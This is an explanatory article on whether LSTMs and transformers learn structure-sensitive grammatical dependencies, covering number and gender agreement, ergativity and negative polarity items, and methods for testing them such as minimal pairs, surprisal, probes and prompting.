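# Whether sequence models learn gender agreement, ergativity, negative polarity and other structure-sensitive dependencies

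## What are structure-sensitive dependencies, and why test sequence models on them?

Many rules of grammar link two words that are not next to each other. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before it. Matching the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly give "is". Linguists call such a link structure-sensitive because it depends on where the two words sit in the structure of the sentence, regardless of how far apart they are.

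Sequence models are neural networks that read words in order. The best known are language models, which learn to predict words from their context and so assign every word a probability in that context. Their designers do not give them rules of grammar. Structure-sensitive dependencies test whether these networks learn sentence structure anyway or rely on rougher regularities, such as which words tend to appear near each other. Researchers first tested singular and plural verbs in English. They have since tested other dependencies, and a network that relies on nearness will make mistakes on each of them.

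French adjectives, for instance, agree in gender with the noun they describe. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* by Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022) gives the example "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where "bleue" agrees with the feminine "robe" although the masculine "sac" is closer.

Basque is an ergative language, so it marks the subject of a transitive verb (a verb with an object) differently from the subject of an intransitive verb, which it marks like an object. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Kryvosheieva and Levy, 2024) gives the example "Saltzaileak tomateak prestatu zituen" ("The salesman prepared the tomatoes"). The auxiliary "zituen" is the form for a singular subject with a plural object. The noun nearest to it, "tomateak", is plural, so a network that treated that noun as the subject would pick the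 wrong auxiliary.

A negative polarity item is a word such as "ever" or "any" that needs a suitable context, typically a negation. "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" is grammatical, but "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous" is not, even though "no" is closer to "ever" in the second sentence. Both examples come from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018).

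Question words can also depend on a distant part of the sentence. In "Which book did the girl who wrote the letter read?", "which book" is the object of "read", even though "letter" is the nearest noun before the verb. Linguists call the empty place after "read", where the object would normally go, a gap.

### Phrases, scope and c-command

Structure here means phrases nested inside other phrases. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit. For example, "they" can replace "the keys to the cabinet" but not "cabinet are on". A phrase gets its grammatical features from one of its words, called the head. The head of "the keys to the cabinet" is "keys", so the phrase is plural. The word "cabinet" is inside a smaller phrase, "to the cabinet", where its number does not affect the verb.

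Linguists draw this nesting as a tree. In the tree for the good sentence about the authors, the top point stands for the whole sentence and has two branches. The left branch leads to the subject, "no authors that the security guards like", and the right branch leads to the verb phrase, "have ever been famous". The subject then divides into "no authors" and the relative clause "that the security guards like".

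In such a tree, point A c-commands point B when neither contains the other and the lowest branching point above A is also above B. Put more simply, a phrase c-commands whatever branches off beside it and everything inside that neighbour. In the good sentence, the subject that begins with "no" branches off beside the verb phrase, which contains "ever", so the subject c-commands "ever". In the bad sentence, "no security guards" is inside the relative clause. The lowest branching point above it covers only "no security guards like", so it does not c-command "ever" and cannot license it (make it acceptable). This is so even though only four words separate "no" from "ever" in the bad sentence, against seven in the good one.

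The scope of a word such as "not" is the part of the sentence it affects, and c-command is one way of stating that scope. *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (Jumelet and Hupkes, 2018) gives the example "Bill did not buy any books", where the scope of "not" is the verb phrase "buy any books", which includes "any". Without "not", nothing in the sentence would license "any". Marvin and Linzen treat the rule that polarity items must be in the scope of negation as a first approximation, since questions and several other constructions also permit them.

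### How an LSTM and a transformer carry information forward

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network: it takes in one word at a time and updates a memory of fixed size after each. Every word arrives as a vector, a list of numbers that the network has learned for that word. For a single memory cell the update is

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × new content

Here *f* (the forget gate) and *i* (the input gate) are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each word from that word and its own previous output. Another gate controls how much of the memory enters the output, which the network uses to compute a probability for each word in its vocabulary.

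For the network to prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", some cell or combination of cells has to record the plural at "keys" and hold it until the verb. In the simplest case, the forget gate *f* stays near 1 and the input gate *i* stays near 0 during "to the cabinet". If *i* rises at "cabinet", the singular may overwrite the plural. A relative clause is harder to handle because it can put another subject and verb between the main subject and its verb.

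A transformer keeps a separate vector for every word and relates the vectors through an operation called attention. At the current word the network computes a query vector *q*. For each word it can see, it computes a key vector *k* and a value vector. It then compares the query with every key:

weight of word *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all visible words

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights add up to 1, and the network adds the values, each multiplied by its weight, to what it already holds for the current word. One such unit is an attention head, and a transformer has many, stacked in layers. The model pythia-1b, in which *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines number agreement, has 16 layers with 8 heads each. Information about the order of the words enters the calculation separately.

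Attention gives a model direct access to earlier words, so a noun ten words back is as easy to reach as the most recent one. The difficulty is giving weight to the right noun. Direct access was not enough at first. Marvin and Linzen describe an experiment by Tran and colleagues (2018) in which an attention-only model predicted ordinary text slightly better than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on hard agreement cases.

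Neither design has a built-in grammar. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the words that occur in the text become more probable, and nobody labels subjects or draws syntax trees. If the network ends up treating "keys" and "cabinet" differently, it has learned the difference from sequences of words.

### How the question arose with number agreement

Number agreement is perhaps the oldest test of syntax in neural networks (Studdiford and Misra, 2026, *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*). In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Elman tested small recurrent networks on artificial languages with relative clauses. Modern work begins with *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which moved the test to natural text.

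They drew about 1.35 million sentences with a present-tense verb from Wikipedia, using 9 percent for training and 90 percent for testing. An LSTM with 50 units processed each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. During training, it received the correct answer for each sentence. It erred in only 0.83 percent of the test cases.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because another network that Linzen and colleagues trained on only the common nouns, in their original order, erred in just 4.2 percent of cases. So around 95 percent of agreement in ordinary text can be solved without syntax, since most subjects are close to their verbs and most nouns in between don't cause errors.

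An attractor is an intervening word with the wrong feature, like "cabinet" after "keys". When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5 percent for singular subjects and 5.4 percent for plural ones, while the nouns-only network failed 46.4 percent of the time. With four attractors, the full network was wrong in 17.6 percent of cases and the nouns-only network in as many as 84 percent, so the full network was clearly using words other than nouns. With a single attractor, its error rate was 3.2 percent without a relative clause, 9.9 percent when a word such as "that" introduced the clause, and 25 percent when the clause had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". The network had learned something about structure, but it relied heavily on function words to identify it.

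All this was with direct training on singular and plural. Linzen and colleagues also varied the training task:

- Choosing between two forms of a given verb produced 0.8 percent errors.
- Judging whole sentences as grammatical or not produced 2.5 percent.
- Plain language modelling, with the network then scored on which verb form it made more probable, produced 6.78 percent, worse than the nouns-only network.

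The language model did worse than chance on sentences with several attractors. A much larger model from Google, with over a billion parameters, still had an error rate of 28.5 percent on sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not sufficient training for learning dependencies of this kind.

The conclusion lasted about two years. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, saw a further weakness in the test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network might choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To rule this out, they took sentences from parsed corpora in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, with at least three words between the two agreeing words, and made nine nonsense versions of each. They replaced every content word with a random one of the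 same word class and grammatical features, which preserved the grammar of number but removed the meaning. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

They trained LSTMs with up to 650 units per layer purely as language models, on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each language. Their baseline was an n-gram model, which counts sequences of up to five words. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which each model gave the correct form the higher probability.

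| Language | Original sentences tested | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word counts, original | Five-word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

Meaning helped, since accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points without it, but it was not the main reason for the network's accuracy, and short word sequences explained little. Italian speakers on the same task scored 94.5 percent on the original sentences and 88.4 percent on the nonsense versions, only two or three points above the network. The English result deserves less weight than the others because it rests on 41 sentences and two constructions, and some of the sentences are ambiguous. For example, "needs" could be a noun after "if you have any questions or".

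Gulordava and colleagues' English model greatly outperformed the earlier language models on the 2016 test and came close to the network trained directly on the task. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same result in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. Their error rates, in percent, show the improvement.

| Language model | No attractor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
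|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues, 50 units | 6.8 | 32.6 | about 50 | about 65 | about 70 |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 50 units | 2.4 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.65 |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 350 units | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |

Kuncoro and colleagues attribute the improvement to capacity, and their larger network does halve the errors on hard cases. But their 50-unit network already makes half as many errors with four attractors as the 2016 network of the same size, so the details of training must account for a good part of the difference. Gulordava and colleagues also stressed careful tuning. Errors still rise with each added attractor in all three rows.

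Kuncoro and colleagues also found that networks that build a phrase tree as they go cut errors by about 30 percent on sentences with four or five attractors. A plain LSTM trained on the same trees, written out as a sequence of symbols, did not improve. Early transformer results were even better on the hard cases. Jia (2019), in a Stanford blog post with the same title as the Kuncoro paper, reports error rates of 3 to 4 percent for the transformer BERT, whether there was one attractor or four. BERT uses the words after the verb as well as those before it, so its error rates are hard to compare with the LSTMs'.

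### What number agreement leaves open

Models have since come close to perfect scores on this test, at least in English. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, compared 42 models on agreement between subjects and verbs or participles in 101 languages. The largest model of each family scored between 96 and 99.5 percent on English. On the languages with the least text online, the multilingual models scored only about 72 to 81 percent. Attractors still reduced how strongly the models preferred the right form, but distance alone did not. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test "fairly simple" because very small models already average 95.8 percent across European languages.

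High scores of this sort are hard to interpret. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed small transformers through training and split the agreement scores by type of sentence. At first the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are" because "is" is more frequent. Then they began to follow the noun directly before the verb, so accuracy rose on easy sentences and fell on those with an attractor. All types improved together only after that. A model could stop at the middle stage and still produce grammatical text most of the time.

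There is also evidence that current models' handling of number goes beyond remembered word pairs. Studdiford and Misra taught a pair of invented nouns to two transformers that accept images. One noun went with pictures of a single imaginary creature and the other with pictures of several, under identical captions, so the text didn't show which noun was plural. They changed only the vectors of the new words. The models then chose the right verb for these nouns more often than chance, even across three attractors, though less often than for familiar nouns. This is fairly strong evidence of abstraction, but number is one feature with two values, and a network could handle it well without mastering anything else in the grammar. Linzen and colleagues left open whether their findings would carry over to other constructions.

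Gender agreement requires different knowledge from number agreement. A speaker chooses the singular or the plural to fit the intended meaning, as Sukumaran and colleagues note, whereas gender belongs to the noun. Nothing about a dress makes the French word "robe" feminine, so a model has to learn the gender of each noun and then apply it to an adjective several words later. The article doesn't always help, since "la" and "le" both become "les" in the plural.

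With ergative marking, the form of a noun depends on the verb. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, illustrate this with an imaginary ergative English, in which people would say "she sleeps" but "her sees they". A model must determine whether the verb takes an object, as well as identify the subject and its number. In Hindi, the subject takes the marker "ne" only if the clause is transitive and the verb is also perfective, a form that presents the action as complete. Linguists call a system with such an additional condition split ergativity.

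Whether a polarity item such as "any" is acceptable depends on meaning as well as structure. In an example that Jumelet and Hupkes take from the linguistic literature, "Every student with any sense left" is acceptable but "Some student with any sense left" is not. The two sentences have the same syntactic tree, but "every" and "some" allow different inferences. If every student left, then every tall student left, but if some student left, it does not follow that some tall student did. A model that had learned phrase structure perfectly but not the meanings of these words would fail here. Linguists also have no complete theory of which contexts license polarity items, so a model's behaviour is harder to judge than it is with verb endings.

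A question word and its gap share no feature. The model has to predict a gap later in the sentence, possibly several clauses away, and Linzen and colleagues suspected that such links might need richer representations of syntax than agreement does. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines these links alongside number agreement and pronoun gender, covering fifteen languages in all. Not every test applies to every language. Chinese has no grammatical number, so subject–verb number agreement can't be tested there, and evidence about structure has to come from other dependencies.

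## How is a model's grammatical knowledge tested, and what does a correct preference show?

The standard measure of a language model is perplexity, which reflects how well, on average, the model predicts each word of an unseen text. Marvin and Linzen point out that perplexity is a weak test of grammar because few sentences are hard enough to require knowledge of syntax. Researchers therefore test grammar separately, on sentences they choose for the purpose, and call this targeted syntactic evaluation.

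### From a sentence pair to an accuracy score

The researcher builds a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The pair counts as a success if the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability. The model's accuracy is the share of successes over many pairs. The model receives no training on the task and no labels.

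Take the French sentence "La robe avec le sac est bleue" and its ungrammatical partner, which ends in the masculine "bleu". Suppose that after "La robe avec le sac est" the model gives "bleue" a probability of 1/64 and "bleu" 1/128. (These figures and those in the table are invented.) Researchers often convert such probabilities to surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

The surprisal is 6 bits for "bleue", the correct form, and 7 bits for "bleu". Each extra bit halves a word's probability, so the model assigns "bleue" twice the probability of "bleu", and the pair counts as a success.

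One correct preference could be luck, or the model might prefer feminine adjectives in general. A fair test therefore includes subjects of both genders, each with intervening nouns of both genders.

| Beginning of the sentence | Surprisal of "bleue" | Surprisal of "bleu" | Correct form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La robe avec la ceinture est (the dress with the belt is) | 5 | 8 | bleue | success |
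| La robe avec le sac est (the dress with the bag is) | 6 | 7 | bleue | success |
| Le sac avec le ruban est (the bag with the ribbon is) | 9 | 5 | bleu | success |
| Le sac avec la robe est (the bag with the dress is) | 5 | 6 | bleu | failure |

The accuracy is 75 percent, but this average does not show that the model is right on both pairs without an attractor and on only one of the two with an attractor. A model that always chose "bleu" would score 50 percent on this balanced set, and so would a model that matched the adjective to the nearest noun. Accuracy also does not reflect the size of the preference, so the 4-bit margin in the third row counts for no more than the 1-bit margin in the second.

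The most widely used collection of such pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 English datasets of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 categories that include agreement, polarity items and links between question words and gaps.

### Scoring one word or the whole sentence

Comparing two forms of one word works only if the sentences differ in that word alone and everything that decides between the forms comes before it. The comparison fails for Marvin and Linzen's pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". The sentences differ in their first word, but either word can start a grammatical sentence, and the error in the second sentence appears only at "ever".

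Languages that put the verb last raise the same difficulty. In Hindi, whether the subject should carry the marker "ne" depends on the verb, which normally ends the clause. When a model has processed only the subject, the verb hasn't appeared yet, so the probability it assigns to "ne" mostly reflects how common the marker is.

Marvin and Linzen's solution was to compare whole sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so its surprisal is the sum of the words' surprisals. But that sum also includes surprisal that has nothing to do with the rule. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "No" has a surprisal of 11 bits at the start of a sentence and "Most" only 8, while "ever" has 6 bits after "No students have" and 8 after "Most students have". These words contribute 17 bits to the grammatical sentence and 16 to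 the ungrammatical one. If the other words have the same surprisal in both sentences, the model fails the pair even though it assigns "ever" four times the probability in the right context. With a common licensor and a rare substitute, a model could pass without having learned anything about polarity items.

It is often better to compare the surprisal of the same word, here "ever", in the two contexts, because the word's overall frequency then cancels out. To do this, someone must mark the word where the error becomes apparent. Li and Kim (2026) report in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* that 40 of BLiMP's 67 datasets have such marks.

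Another weakness of scoring a single word is that the "wrong" form may be the start of something correct, an ambiguity that a complete sentence resolves. After "La robe est", "bleu" could begin "bleu marine" (navy blue), which does not change for gender. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in English, where "experience" after "The officer" could be a plural verb, which would be wrong, or a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming".

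Models like BERT, which predict a word from the words on both sides of it, do not produce a sentence probability in this way. Researchers instead hide each word or word piece in turn and add up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden ones. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) uses a version of this method that works from left to right. The total is a substitute for a sentence probability, so it is safer to compare totals within one model than between different kinds of model.

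### Crossing a correct licensor with a misplaced one

A correct preference doesn't show why the model got the pair right. Suppose a model finds "any" more likely in "No managers that respected the guard have had any luck" than in the same sentence beginning with "The". It may have learned that "no" must c-command "any", or only that "any" is more likely whenever "no" appears earlier in the sentence. To distinguish these explanations, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, use a two-by-two design, which varies two positions in the sentence independently.

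| | Sentence | "No" on the subject | "no" in the relative clause | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No managers that respected the guard have had any luck | yes | no | yes |
| B | The managers that respected no guard have had any luck | no | yes | no |
| C | The managers that respected the guard have had any luck | no | no | no |
| D | No managers that respected no guard have had any luck | yes | yes | yes |

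The "no" in the relative clause is a misplaced licensor: it comes before "any" but cannot license it. A model passes an item only if the probability of "any" meets three conditions:

- It is higher in A than in C, so a correctly placed "no" helps.
- It is higher in D than in B, so a correctly placed "no" still helps when there is a misplaced one too.
- It is higher in A than in B, so a correctly placed "no" helps more than a misplaced one.

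A model that responds to any earlier "no" meets the first condition. If it also counts how many there are, it meets the second, because D has two and B has one. It fails the third, because A and B have one each and the "no" in B is closer to "any". If the test had used only A and C, such a model would have seemed to have learned the rule.

A model is also less likely to pass by chance than with a single pair, where the chance is 50 percent. Four probabilities can fall in 24 orders, and five of these meet all three conditions, so a random model passes about 21 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 5/32.

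The design still has gaps. It doesn't compare B with C, so a model can pass even if a misplaced "no" partly misleads it. Both grammatical sentences also begin with "No", so a model that had only learned to expect "any" in such sentences would meet all three conditions without having learned anything about c-command.

Hu and colleagues assembled 34 sets of English test sentences. Most have a design like that of the sets on links between question words and gaps, which vary whether there is a question word and whether there is a gap. Random guessing would score about 25 percent overall. Every neural network scored appreciably higher than that, but a model that counts five-word sequences never did. The best network, the transformer GPT-2-XL, scored more than twice as high as the worst, an LSTM.

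They also trained four kinds of network on between 1 and 42 million words of news text. The kind of network affected the scores more than the amount of text did, and perplexity predicted the scores poorly. Most of the networks did badly on the licensing tests, which cover polarity items and reflexive pronouns such as "themselves". The published GPT-2 models, trained on far more text, did best on these tests too. All of these models are old and small by 2026 standards, so the test design remains more useful than the ranking of models.

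### Why probability is not grammaticality

All these tests treat a higher probability as a sign of grammaticality, but an ungrammatical string can be more probable than a grammatical one. Futrell's (2026) lecture *What can language models tell us about language?* gives an example from GPT-2. The ungrammatical "Snails died the old" has a surprisal of about 49 bits and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 55, which makes the ungrammatical string 64 times as likely.

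Some linguists think this undermines the whole method. Roni Katzir argues that language models have no distinction between what is likely and what is grammatical. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that if probability did reflect grammar, grammatical sentences should fall above some probability threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, respond with a theory of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message *m* and expresses it either grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence *s* adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

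P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) × P(*g* | *m*) × P(*m*), summed over all *m* and *g*

They assume that each message has one grammatical wording, that errors have a small probability *ε* that varies little from message to message, and that an ungrammatical sentence is usually a slip from a similar grammatical one. For two sentences with the same message, this gives approximately

log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(*m*)

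log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(*m*) + log *ε* + a constant

When two sentences express the same message, subtracting one log probability from the other cancels the message's probability and leaves the error's effect. If the messages differ, the difference in their probabilities remains and can outweigh that effect, as it does in the example of the snails and the crustaceans.

The result therefore depends on which word is changed. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people mostly write about one moon and "The moon emerge" could be a slip for "The moon emerges". Changing the verb instead, by comparing "The moons emerge" with "The moons emerges", would keep the unusual plural in both sentences.

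Hu and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using a small and a larger model for each language.

The first prediction is that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, but less closely when the sentences differ more in meaning. The results match this prediction in both languages. It is the least informative of the three predictions, because even a model that only counted short word sequences would give similar probabilities to two sentences that differ by one word.

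The second prediction is that larger differences in probability within a pair should go with larger differences in how acceptable people find the two sentences. This was also true in both languages. The link should weaken as the two sentences in a pair become less alike, and it did in English but not clearly in the much smaller Chinese set.

Finally, probability should be poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that are not in matched pairs. Hu and colleagues tested raw probability and four adjusted scores, some of which correct for length or word frequency. For each score, they measured the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. This chance never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 means no separation, while the models got about 80 percent of the matched pairs right. So no score gives a usable threshold for grammaticality,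 although with the best scores the gap in performance between unmatched sentences and matched pairs is fairly small.

This answers the argument about thresholds well, because even a model with a perfect grammar would assign some messages higher probability than others, and so would have no threshold either. Leivada and colleagues also object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the system being tested, and that these models learn to assign probabilities, not to judge sentences. But the theory shows only that a pair can reveal grammatical knowledge, not that a model represents grammaticality separately from likelihood, which has to be tested by other methods.

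### Classifiers and prompts

One alternative is to train a network directly on the right forms, as Linzen and colleagues did in 2016. Success does not show whether the network would also learn the rule by predicting words.

A diagnostic classifier, or probe, doesn't change the trained model. The researcher collects the model's internal vectors for many sentences and trains a small classifier to read a grammatical property from them. Li and Kim use a probe so simple that it can hardly learn grammar by itself. They average the vectors of grammatical sentences and subtract the average for ungrammatical ones to get a direction, *θ*. After centring the vectors, they classify a new sentence with vector *x* as grammatical if *θ*·*x* is above zero.

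They applied this to 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that sentence probability, plausibility and similar properties did not fully explain. A direction found with one set of rules also worked for many others and, to some degree, in other languages. This is evidence against the view that models represent only how likely a sentence is. Still, a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it when choosing words. To find out, researchers have to change the network's internal values and see how its output changes.

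The simplest method is to ask the model. This is often the only option with commercial models, whose owners may not reveal word probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, report that OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models two days before their paper was accepted. But the model's answers can be biased. Models asked about one sentence at a time tend to answer "yes", so *Explain-then-Process* (2025) presents both sentences of a pair together and varies their order.

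Hu and Levy compared probability measurements with prompting on 735 English minimal pairs. They measured the probabilities of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also asked six models, from small versions of Flan-T5 to GPT-3.5, whether each sentence was good English or which of the two was better. The probabilities nearly always gave higher accuracy. Showing both sentences in the prompt helped, but the answers still did not match the probabilities closely. To answer a prompt correctly, a model must understand the question and report a judgment, as well as know the rule. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

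In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Probabilities were more accurate than prompts in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but prompts were more accurate in models with 70 billion or more. The two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, so the answers do not seem to be reports of the probabilities.

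Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a much wider advantage for prompts in some cases. The sentences in each pair differed in which word was emphasised. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. All 17 models did better than chance when the sentences' probabilities were compared, but the larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family were far more accurate when asked which sentence was better. Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasise words unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and comparing their probabilities becomes noisy. A second experiment replaced the capitals and other emphasis marks with random symbols, and accuracy fell more when measured by probability than by prompt. The same noise could affect artificial sentences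 used to test grammar.

For small models, probabilities are therefore a better guide than prompts, and a failed prompt is only weak evidence that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge. For large models, the two methods give partly independent evidence. Most of the comparison is in English. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) describes this line of work as exclusively English, although Hu and Levy also ran a preliminary test in Mandarin.

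### Templates, frequent words and missing baselines

Many test sentences come from templates. Marvin and Linzen made about 350,000 pairs by filling patterns such as "the [noun] [verb]" with every combination from short word lists. Natural text contains few hard sentences, and automatic parsers make more mistakes on them. Templates avoid both problems and let researchers control what the sentences contain. But the same few words recur throughout, so the pairs amount to far fewer than 350,000 independent tests.

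A model can also answer correctly by relying on word frequency. Marvin and Linzen's n-gram baseline got 79 percent of their simplest agreement pairs right. When it had never seen a noun and verb together, it in effect chose the more frequent verb form. If a study reports 80 percent on such pairs without a similar baseline, readers can't tell whether the network learned more than word counts. The baseline has to be trained on the same text as the network because word counts depend on the text.

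Another useful control is to remove the information that decides the answer. When Pasternak removed the context that determined the right emphasis, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, which exposed a bias in the sentences themselves. In a gender test, one could similarly hide the subject noun and measure how often the model still picks the right adjective.

Newman and colleagues examined how much the choice of verbs matters in English number agreement. They separate two questions that the usual test combines: whether a model can inflect any verb correctly, and whether the verbs it would actually produce are correct. For the first, they test a long list of verbs and weight each equally. For the second, they divide the total probability of the correct forms by the total probability of the correct and incorrect forms together.

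In one example, a model given "The keys to the cabinet" correctly prefers "are" to "is" but wrongly prefers "exists" to "exist". It gets a perfect score if the test uses only the verb "be", and 0.5 if the test weights the two verbs equally. A second measure is the share of probability the model assigns to the correct forms. If "are" and "exist" together have 70 percent of the probability of the four forms, the score is 0.7.

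Of the 3,562 verbs collected, between 980 and 1,265 were usable with each of the four models. The GPT-2 results show how far the measures can diverge.

| Sentences | Usual test, few verbs | Many verbs, equal weight | Many verbs, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ("The author laughs") | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Verb in a subordinate clause ("The bankers knew the officer smiles") | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
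| Across a relative clause ("The farmer that the parents love swims") | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The usual test overstated how general these models' knowledge was. Scores fell by up to 40 percent on verbs to which a model gave low probability in the context, though there were often few such verbs to test. Part of GPT-2's drop on simple sentences may also come from words like "experience" that can be either verbs or nouns.

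A short verb list can also make a model look worse than it is. In a test with only three verbs, BERT wrongly preferred "like" to "likes" for the blank in "The senators that the skater ___ are young". But the verbs it gave the highest probability, such as "meets", "encounters" and "sees", were all in the correct form. A good score on a few common words is reasonable evidence of what a model will write, but weaker evidence that it has a rule it can apply to any word. The same is true of gender tests with a handful of adjectives.

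### Where the evidence is thin

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is the fullest survey of this research. It reviews 337 articles up to July 2025, with 1,015 results on the syntax of transformers. English appears in 91 percent of the articles and is the only language studied in 69 percent. BERT accounts for 30 percent of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58 percent. Parts of speech, agreement and sentence structure get the most attention, while polarity items and the links between question words and gaps get much less. The survey leaves out studies that focus on recurrent networks, although those studies supply much of the early evidence on gender and ergativity.

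Graichen and colleagues planned to summarise what all the articles show about models' knowledge, but the articles' definitions and methods differed too much, so they compared BLiMP scores instead. Models averaged 72 percent, where chance is 50. Median scores were above 85 percent for the agreement categories but below 75 percent for polarity items and for island effects, which are restrictions on where a gap can occur. The best model with complete results, RoBERTa-large, matched or exceeded people in 7 of 11 categories.

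These averages include many small models, some trained on little text, so they do not describe the models of 2026. The contrast between agreement and the other dependencies is also tentative, because only 11 of the 25 articles with usable BLiMP scores reported them by category.

BLiMP includes only errors that fit neatly into a minimal pair, and its overall score gives equal weight to phenomena of very different difficulty. Because it is in English, it also cannot test adjectives that agree in gender or verbs that follow an ergative pattern. Researchers have had to build tests in other languages for those.

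## Can models keep track of grammatical gender across a sentence?

Sukumaran and colleagues tested whether an LSTM could match French adjectives and participles to the gender of a noun several words earlier. They used the same design as Gulordava and colleagues, with two layers of 650 units, and trained it to predict the next word on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. Their results are averages over the five best training runs, each with different random starting values.

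They checked number agreement first. The network scored 95 percent overall and 100 percent on simple sentences such as "les pilotes retournent" ("the pilots return"). Its weakest result was 71 percent on sentences like "les auteurs que les gardes aiment retournent" ("the authors that the guards like return"), which have a second subject inside a relative clause.

The gender test combined 40 nouns with 15 adjectives or participles and 30 intervening phrases. Some of these phrases contained only gender-neutral words, up to 11 in a row. For example, five neutral words separate the noun from the adjective in "la robe que j'aime beaucoup est bleue" ("the dress that I like a lot is blue"). Adding more neutral words did not lower accuracy, so distance alone was not a problem for this network.

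The table gives percent accuracy on short sentences with at most two neutral words. The examples show adjectives, and the participle sentences have the same form ("la robe est tombée", "the dress fell").

| Beginning of the sentence | Subject's article shows gender | Attractor's article shows gender | Attractor has the subject's number | Adjective | Participle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| la robe est | yes | no attractor | no attractor | 98 | 100 |
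| les robes sont | no | no attractor | no attractor | 99 | 100 |
| la robe avec le sac est | yes | yes | yes | 91 | 97 |
| les robes avec les sacs sont | no | no | yes | 86 | 92 |
| la robe avec les sacs est | yes | no | no | above 95 | above 95 |
| les robes avec le sac sont | no | yes | no | above 95 | above 95 |

### Does the network follow the articles?

An attractor of the same number lowered the network's score by 7 points on singular adjectives and 13 on plural ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the articles explain the difference. In the singular, "la" shows that "robe" is feminine, but the plural "les" doesn't mark gender, so the network must get it from the noun. The larger drop in the plural may mean that the network was relying on the article in the singular, and they question whether its rule for gender is abstract.

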